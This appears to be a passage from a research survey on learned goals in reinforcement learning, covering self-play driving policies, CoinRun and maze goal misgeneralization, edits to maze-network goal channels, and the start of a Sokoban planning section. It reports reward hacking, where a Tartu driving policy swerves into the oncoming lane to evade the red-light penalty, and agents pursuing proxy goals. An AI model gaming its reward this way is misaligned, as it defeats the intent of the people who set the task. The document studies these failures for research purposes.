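| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The artificial maps were CARLA's own, so the CARLA routes were less new to the policy than the other two tests. The rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy as driving among recorded human drivers. IDM makes each vehicle follow a path and keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The results are strong evidence that the policy can handle new roads and traffic that drives differently from it, but weaker evidence that it can share a road with people.

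The same caution applies to the team's figure of 3 million km between incidents on average. For that test, they filled the roads with copies of the policy and gave every copy coefficients that favour safety.

The policy also receives exact positions rather than camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses a policy of this kind, again with random coefficients, to teach a second network to drive from images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the second network scored 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best system trained on human trajectories.

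Training without human data still required people to decide what good driving is. The designers wrote norms such as staying in lane and not running red lights into the nine reward terms. They also had to adjust the simulated world to suit the reward. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a waypoint worth 1 loses about 3% of its value if the vehicle waits 10 seconds for it and 18% if it waits a minute. If running a red light carries a penalty of 0.1 and the discount is the only loss from waiting, the vehicle gets more reward by waiting out a 10-second light but less by waiting out a one-minute light.

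The team therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training, and reports that the trained policy also waited at much longer ones. The policy has no memory, so its actions cannot depend on how long it has been waiting. It learned to stop at red lights in training, where stopping earned more reward, and it still stops at longer lights, where going might earn more.

### The price of a collision in Tartu

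Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a smaller system on the same principles. They hope to use it on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and so trained it on a detailed map of the city. A vehicle earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and a collision with another vehicle at speed $v$, in metres per second, gives it a reward of

$$R = -C\,(1 + 0.1\,v), \qquad C \sim U(0, 1)$$

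where $C$ is the vehicle's collision coefficient, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the bracket equals 2. A vehicle with $C = 0.05$ then loses 0.1, which is less than half a waypoint, and one with $C = 0.9$ loses 1.8, or more than seven waypoints.

Suppose a vehicle can reach a waypoint only by forcing its way through a gap at this speed. For the vehicle with $C = 0.05$, this pays even if a crash is certain, because $0.25 - 0.1 = 0.15$ is still positive and it can drive on afterwards. For the vehicle with $C = 0.9$, a collision ends the run, so it loses the waypoint as well. If $p$ is the probability of a crash, forcing the gap pays only when

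$$(1-p) \times 0.25 > 1.8\,p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{0.25}{2.05} \approx 0.12$$

The actual threshold is lower because the vehicle also loses all the reward it could have earned later. Waiting usually only delays reaching the waypoint, which also gives both vehicles less reason to force the gap.

In the Tartu system, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s ranges from zero to eight times the reward for reaching a waypoint. The two are equal when $C$ is 0.125, so for one vehicle in eight the penalty is smaller than the reward. Gigaflow's formula adds the speed term instead of multiplying by it, and its waypoints are worth 1, so its penalty at the same speed has a narrower range, from one to four times the waypoint reward.

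### Whether behaviour follows the coefficients

Sisask and colleagues checked the effect of the coefficients in the last tenth of training. Of the collisions between vehicles, 49% involved a vehicle with a collision coefficient under 0.1. If the coefficient made no difference, about 19% would, because that is the share of random pairs that include such a vehicle. Pairs in which both coefficients were under 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

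The simulator assigns coefficients at random, so the coefficient must cause the difference. However, some of the effect may come from the rule for ending runs. A collision ends a vehicle's run only if its coefficient is at least 0.5, so a vehicle with a lower coefficient stays on the road and can crash again.

When the other driver was reckless, a vehicle with a high coefficient was not much safer than one with a medium coefficient. The researchers suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, which limits what one can do alone.

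Other coefficients also had clear effects. Each vehicle has a randomly drawn preferred offset from the centre of its lane, up to 30 cm to either side, and the vehicles kept close to it except near the right-hand limit, where there may not have been enough room. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road hit its edge more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 did not lower the rate further, probably because driving into the edge rarely gains anything and so even a small penalty prevents it.

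In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) made aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one trained policy by fixing ten reward weights at different values. These weights are the policy's goal input, and changing them changes how it drives, as the working test of goal-directedness requires. The network does not need retraining.

Like π*0.6's labels, the reward weights get their meaning only from training, so a higher weight is not guaranteed to produce more careful driving outside the training range.

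### A way around the red light

Sisask and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA with all the reward coefficients, including the one for red lights, set to the highest values used in training. The policy still committed many red-light violations. The researchers inspected 110 of these and found that about 84% came from a difference in the rules. CARLA counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the stop line but before it has fully entered the junction.

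In the other 16%, the policy exploited a gap in the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a vehicle for crossing that line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy steered into that lane and drove through the junction without a penalty.

The published formulas suggest why this can yield a higher reward. With the coefficients at their highest, the penalty for crossing the red line is 1. The penalty for facing against the direction of the lane is about 0.025 per step, or 0.25 for a one-second detour, if the simulator compares the car with the oncoming lane. Raising the red-light coefficient would only make the detour more attractive by comparison, because the detour never incurs that penalty.

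This is reward hacking, because the policy earned the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. The remedy here is to change the reward, and the researchers propose a further penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations, since as far as they know its lights and penalties worked in much the same way.

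### Giving way without a rule

The Tartu reward has no term for letting pedestrians cross. The researchers placed a pedestrian at the side of a crosswalk in 64 scenarios, and the policy stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was walking across, the policy gave way in 85% of cases, mostly by passing behind the person without stopping before the crosswalk. In the other 15%, it drove across in front of the person.

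Collision avoidance probably explains much of the policy's yielding to moving pedestrians. It is harder to explain why the policy stops for stationary pedestrians. Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths across the road and did not react to cars, so the policy may have learned that an object at the kerb can soon be in its way. The researchers did not test this explanation.

They also built 63 scenarios in which two cars would collide if neither changed speed. One car was on a main road, and the other was on a side road behind a stop line, which in this system means "give way". The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first, contrary to the traffic rule.

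The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated all 63 scenarios. The outcome changed in only one. The policy had therefore learned to settle who goes first, almost certainly from cues other than the lines, such as the cars' positions and speeds. This behaviour fits the reward, which penalises crashes but has no term for priority. Adjusting the coefficients can't correct it, because they only change the balance between existing terms. The researchers say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, so adding a suitable term isn't simple.

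The policy followed some traffic norms that had no reward term of their own. For example, it changed lanes in time in 127 of 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, though for left turns it did so only one to three seconds before turning.

The Tartu models performed far worse than Gigaflow. On the three sets of CARLA routes, the better-studied Tartu model, a transformer, scored 29, 17 and 23, while Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. On Waymax, the transformer's collision rate was 2.2%, about five times Gigaflow's 0.43%. The transformer has about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow, trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, and had never driven on CARLA's maps.

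The policy's low CARLA scores, compared with Gigaflow's, came largely from running red lights and stop signs, leaving the road and taking wrong turns. Its rate of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Some of the stop-sign violations resulted from the training, which had treated all stop lines as "give way". In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was no other car the policy needed to respond to. In 14%, failing to stop created a dangerous situation.

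### Conventions that work only among copies

Two cars running a policy that lets the side road go first can drive together without trouble, but problems appear when one of them meets a driver with a different convention. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but crash otherwise. Self-play can settle on either convention, and both work perfectly among copies of the same policy. A policy that learned to keep left would crash every time it met a driver who keeps right, and more self-play would not reveal this.

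In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call such strategies effective but "alien". They point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow reduces this risk with its rewards for lane position and its varied drivers, but its designers have to anticipate each norm.

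Distelzweig and colleagues measured how self-play policies perform in unfamiliar traffic. They selected 1,000 scenes with many interactions from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A policy scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane keeping. The self-play policy they tested had a simple reward and took no coefficients as input. The table compares it with two rule-based planners, IDM and PDM, and with SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic.

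| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy did best when driving among copies of itself and lost about a third of its score among replayed humans. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its training partners. This is less certain because IDM and PDM, which follow fixed rules and cannot have adapted to any partner, lost 41% and 29% of their scores in the same comparison. Replayed humans follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, which makes them harder for most planners to drive among.

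SMART is the exception: it did slightly better among replayed humans than in self-play traffic. This is consistent with the idea that human conventions help among human drivers, but the self-play policy still scored marginally higher than SMART, at 38.8 to 37.7.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues propose adding a small amount of human data to self-play. They first train a policy $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of recorded driving and then freeze it as an anchor. A new policy $\pi$ learns by self-play with a very simple reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Its loss includes a penalty for departing from the anchor:

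$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o) \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The first part is the PPO loss, which Gigaflow also uses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. The penalty is large when the new policy very rarely takes an action that the anchor often takes. Suppose the anchor brakes half the time in some situation and accelerates the other half. The penalty is 0.02 if the new policy brakes 40% of the time, and 1.6 if it brakes 1% of the time.

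The only part of this penalty that depends on $\theta$ is $-\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, which is the cloning loss with the anchor as the demonstrator. The situations come from the new policy's own driving, as in DAgger. The method therefore combines imitation and reinforcement learning at every step. The anchor also provides target action probabilities in situations that the 30 minutes of recordings never covered, though these targets may be poor.

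The team tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. The first row of the table shows self-play without an anchor. SMART again learned by imitation. A collision counts as at-fault if the tested car caused it.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
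| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third, and more data made little further difference. But the policy left the road more often, so the share of runs that ended safely at the goal hardly changed. The improvement was mainly in how the car behaved around others. Collisions were also less severe with the anchor, with 2.0% involving a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it.

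The anchored policy also drove less hurriedly, averaging 64 steps per run instead of 38. Discounting favors early arrival, whereas people usually aim to arrive on time. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, the score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART drove most like the recordings, scoring 0.755, but did not have the lowest crash rate.

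Cornelisse and colleagues count only the driving they imitated as human data, although the road maps, starting positions and destinations in their training scenes also came from Waymo's recordings. Replayed humans cannot react, so they are an imperfect substitute for real ones. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model was trained on the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes, and the self-play training also used recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists. This makes it hard to tell how much the anchor contributed. The method of Cornelisse and colleagues controls every road user by self-play, so the anchor is its only source of human driving behaviour.

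The anchor shapes the network only during training, whereas reward coefficients are also inputs to the finished policy. To adopt another country's driving conventions, an operator would have to train a new anchor on driving from that country and repeat the self-play, which took the team 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

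## Learned goals that differ from the reward: CoinRun and the maze network

A policy can learn an unintended goal even when its reward has no gap like the one at the red light, if nothing in its training distinguishes that goal from the intended one. Researchers showed this in CoinRun, a simple platform game, and in a maze game. Others later examined the inside of the trained maze network to look for its goals.

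### A coin that always lay at the end

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the run. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In each of these levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

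They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The researchers class this as goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills on the new levels but no longer pursued the coin.

When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went to the coin far more often in the test, and larger percentages increased this further.

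Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Agents trained with the coin fixed at the end earned almost the same reward in the test whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably reached it only by accident. Spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere, including far outside that range.

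### Why the reward cannot separate the two goals

Let $R$ be the actual reward, and suppose that another reward, $R'$, gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level and ends the run there. On a training level, an agent reaches the coin and the end at the same step $T$, so

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t = 10\,\gamma^{T} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R'_t$$

An agent that never gets there earns 0 under both rewards. The two returns are therefore equal for every policy, and so are the advantages and the policy gradient. Training with $R'$ and the same random numbers would have produced the same network.

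When the coin is moved in 2% of levels, going to the coin earns slightly more reward than always running to the right. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits a moved coin by accident half the time and otherwise plays perfectly. It averages 9.9 points, compared with 10 for an agent that goes to the coin. On the affected levels, however, the average difference is 5 points, so the actions that lead to the coin there have large advantages.

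The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal, and that many other rewards usually fit too. Langosco and colleagues draw on work by Amin and Singh (2016), who distinguish two causes of this ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in form, as when the coin is worth 10 points instead of 1, which doesn't change the best policy. Other rewards call for different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has not seen. The coin and the end of the level are an example of this second kind of ambiguity, which more varied situations can resolve.

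*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a trained agent can pursue a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. A training method that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training can then return one that pursues the second goal. The result does not establish how likely this is.

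The goal an agent learns then depends on the biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy, meaning a goal correlated with the intended one, if it relies on simpler features or offers more frequent guidance. In CoinRun, moving right is useful throughout a level, whereas the coin matters only at the end.

In one maze experiment, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested in a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent had learned to follow colour more than shape. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the designers intended, since the training reward did not cover either object.

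A proxy can also be a step towards the goal. In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

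### What a 59% success rate means

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. The agent may have got many of these coins without pursuing them, because a level is a long course from left to right, and an agent that runs along it will pass through many of the places where a coin can lie.

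To estimate how often this happens, they wrote a baseline program that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With so many test levels, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it may not come from attraction to the coin, because the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less often, so it survives to pass more coins. Even if skill explained none of the gap, seeking the coin would account for only about 8% of the levels that the baseline misses.

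Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent play. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. This behavior is more informative than the success rate because an agent seeking the coin would turn back, while one just passing coins on its way to the end would act like this.

The tests with invisible coins provide a better baseline: an agent with the same trained skill that cannot see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, and Shah and colleagues found almost no difference. The coin therefore has little or no effect on these agents.

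### Moving right through the wall

The agent goes to the right-hand end of the level, but it might be heading for the tall wall beside the coin or simply moving right for as long as it can. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and continued through it every time. This rules out the wall as its destination and suggests that the agent learned to move right.

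PPO also trains a value function, which here shared most of its network with the policy. The researchers compared the value function's estimates on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the value estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, but the agent kept going.

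The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies from the same reward. Using the value estimates to predict where this agent will go would give the wrong answer, so even a good value function would not guarantee a policy with the intended goal.

### Moving the cheese

The maze experiments show the learned goal in more detail, because the agent has to choose between visible alternatives. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere, but location still influenced it until the region was quite large.

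Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the whole maze as input. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and during training the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a maze of up to 25 × 25.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together at first and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In most of the others it headed for the corner, though in some it reached neither.

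This network therefore pursued the cheese more than half the time. The networks trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the top right 2 × 2 squares, never pursued cheese outside the 5 × 5 region.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their model used three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese along the path, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. Greater distances made the agent less likely to reach it.

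They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it, because the straight-line distance mattered even for paths of equal length. If the agent only maximised discounted reward, only the number of steps would matter. The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered accuracy by less than a point, to 81.7%, and in 4 of the 13 networks they compared, its effect was zero or reversed. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered much more, since leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%.

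### Finding and editing the cheese channels

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive values appear where the cheese is and move with it.

They tested whether these channels affect behaviour by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's behaviour. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, but also some other information.

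The researchers then did without a second maze and changed just one activation out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5 at a point of their choice in channel 55. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This cannot be a replay like the one in the patched π0.5, because one number cannot contain a route. The later layers still had to combine the new location with the walls in the image.

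The edit had limits. To measure its strength, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step towards a target square, using the geometric mean over the path:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Averaged over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, $P$ was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. $P$ is a per-step probability, so the chance of following a whole path is lower. An agent with a probability of 0.95 at every step would follow a 20-step path without deviating only 36% of the time. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also process the cheese's position outside these channels.

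Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and their edits retargeting. A more cautious description is that the edits change the cheese location the network represents, but not how it responds to cheese. A steering experiment supports this reading. When they subtracted a vector, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they inspected, it behaved just as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the same vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, though it might have if the vector encoded how strongly the agent pursues cheese.

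A vector for the corner came closer to changing the goal. The researchers computed it from two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path further into the top right corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it had no clear effect. With both edits applied, the agent could ignore the cheese and be drawn to the corner at the same time.

### Several goals in one network

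A policy has several context-dependent goals if it can robustly reach more than one outcome and features of the situation predict which one it will pursue. The maze network fits this description reasonably well. It finds its way to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others, although which one it will pursue is hard to predict in about one maze in six.

A single goal with two parts could also produce this kind of behaviour, because the agent's destination would depend on the maze even if its goal never changed. Suppose an agent acted as if the cheese were worth 1 and the corner 0.5, with both values shrinking by 10% for each step needed to reach them. A corner 10 steps away would be worth 0.17. The agent would go for cheese 5 steps away, which would be worth 0.59, but if the cheese were 20 steps away it would be worth only 0.12, and the agent would go to the corner instead.

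The data are some evidence against this simple trade-off. If the agent weighed the two destinations in this way, the distance from the decision square to the corner should help predict its choice. On its own, that distance did no better than always predicting the cheese. The best predictor was the distance between the cheese and the corner, which suggests that the cheese influences the agent less as its position becomes less like those in training.

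*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. It trains maze agents to reach one kind of coloured object, or first one kind and then another. Drawing on psychological models of how animals learn associations, it proposes that a few hidden variables that change during training determine which objects the agents later pursue.

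### Wrong goal, learned habit or missing skill

Researchers agree on what these agents do and disagree about how to describe it. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent has the wrong goal, and they offer a formal test. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

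The first is the probability of the path given an agent pursuing some reward $R$. The second is its probability given a "device" $d$, which responds to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or device is in advance. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if the agent explanation is more likely on average and the policy earns little of the intended reward.

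Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The test thus separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill in a simple case, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that their definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

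Shah and colleagues also speak of a wrong goal, but they add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a model as capable if a little further training or a suitable prompt would enable it to do the task well. Without the capability condition, an agent that cannot reach a moved coin would count as having the wrong goal.

Alexander Turner's (TurnTrout's) essay *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests a different description of the CoinRun agent. If reward only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, there is no reason to expect training to produce a single goal, right or wrong. The agent would then have a set of learned tendencies, such as jumping over gaps and moving right. This better explains why it keeps jumping against the wall at the end of the level, and carries on through the wall when it can. An agent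 whose goal was to reach the end would have no reason to do either. The description also fits the different proxies in the policy and the value function, and the mixed behaviour of the maze network. However, Turner supervised the maze study, so it is not an independent test of his view.

The two descriptions, one wrong goal or a set of tendencies, overlap in practice, because a tendency that brings an agent to the same place in thousands of unfamiliar levels passes the working test for a learned goal. They differ mainly in what they predict under more extreme changes. An agent with one wrong goal should still pursue it consistently, while the behaviour of an agent with a set of tendencies should become inconsistent in ways that depend on the situation.

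A third possible explanation is that the agent fails to recognise the coin away from its usual place. This is hard to rule out for CoinRun, because the coin had no effect on the value estimates anywhere in a level, and a network that never needed to detect the coin may not have learned to. Training with a few moved coins succeeded, but this does not settle the question, because such training could equally well teach an agent to see the coin or to prefer it. A failure of perception is a poor explanation for the maze network, because its channels respond to the cheese in many positions, including some where the agent turns away from it.

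*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moved. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. This counts as a failure of capability, as it did for the agent with the upside-down view. The example is still useful because the policy was a decision tree, so people could read its rules and see, before running any test, that it had not learned to look for the goal.

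### Training on the levels where the goals diverge

Under all three descriptions, the first remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. But designers may not know which situations those are, and a few rare examples may not be enough. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agents learned to collect shields. In longer test runs, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, at the expense of apples. The reward never favoured shields in themselves, but situations without monsters had been too rare in training to correct the behaviour. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem.

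Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a training objective that gives such rare situations more weight. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level $\ell$ and the return that the policy achieves:

$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret on any level, $\min_\pi \max_\ell G(\pi;\ell)$.

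Suppose a mouse can earn up to 1 point per maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it could produce this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in the deployment mazes, the policy could lose almost all the available reward. The minimax objective rules this policy out, because a single maze in which the mouse misses the cheese gives a regret close to 1.

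Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of ordinary training, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy. By contrast, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any mixture of the levels. This guarantee assumes the policy has full information about the level, and a weaker one covers agents that see only part of it.

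In practice, a second program acts as an adversary. It keeps a collection of levels on which the policy seems to have high regret and feeds them back into training. The researchers compared this with ordinary training in three grid games, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. In two of the games, ordinary training produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with only 1% of such levels.

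The best results came from an adversary called ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to its levels. When it could calculate regret exactly, it prevented the problem in all three games for every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. That calculation requires a program that can solve each level, which is feasible for a small grid but rarely for a realistic task.

Without such a solver, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return on a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well on the level. If a level offers 3 points and the agent has always earned 1, the estimated regret is $1 - 1 = 0$ although the true regret is 2, so the adversary discards a level the agent still needs to train on. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

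Minimax-regret training also cannot penalize a proxy goal if no training level separates it from the intended goal and the adversary's edits cannot create such a level. Edits that moved the cheese away from the corner solved the problem even when the original levels always had it there. Designers therefore do not need to identify the proxy in advance, but they do have to make the relevant variation possible. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels. Minimax-regret training would not fix the gap in the red-light penalty, because it measures regret with the same faulty reward.

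Other approaches give the agent information beyond the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), which gives the agent a description of its task in words, and Trinh and colleagues (2024), who study agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. A description can help only if the policy uses it, and robot policies sometimes ignore their instructions when the task can be predicted from the scene alone.

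Armstrong and colleagues used their algorithm, ACE, to make the ambiguity explicit. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved and stored images from the first 50 steps of each, without any reward. ACE then produced two candidate rewards that fitted the training data but differed on the new images. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. An agent trained to maximise the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This rose to 71.70% when a person looked at an example image for each candidate and chose the coin.

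The final stage took only 100,000 steps of training, compared with 200 million for the original agent. This suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed to reach moved coins, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. ACE is proprietary to Aligned AI, where some of the researchers work, so outsiders can't check how it finds its candidates. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the study's title describes the problem as solved. The success rate alone doesn't show how many of these failures came from heading for the wrong place and how many from dying on the way.

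## Learned planning in a Sokoban agent

The maze network's cheese channels show where it is heading but not how it finds the way. Researchers have worked out much of how another agent chooses a route in the puzzle game Sokoban, and found that it learned to plan ahead although nobody gave it a planning method.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Whether a move is good may depend on what happens many moves later.

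The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries its activations, called the hidden state, from one move to the next. The hidden state has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, with each run called a tick. Most of its connections link only neighbouring squares, so information about a distant wall or box usually takes several passes to arrive.

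The designers chose this layout, which suits a game played on a grid. They supplied no planner and no model of how moves change the game, which makes the agent "model-free". By contrast, systems such as MuZero run a search algorithm on a separate model of the game.

### Reading future moves from a single square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and looked for each of the three.

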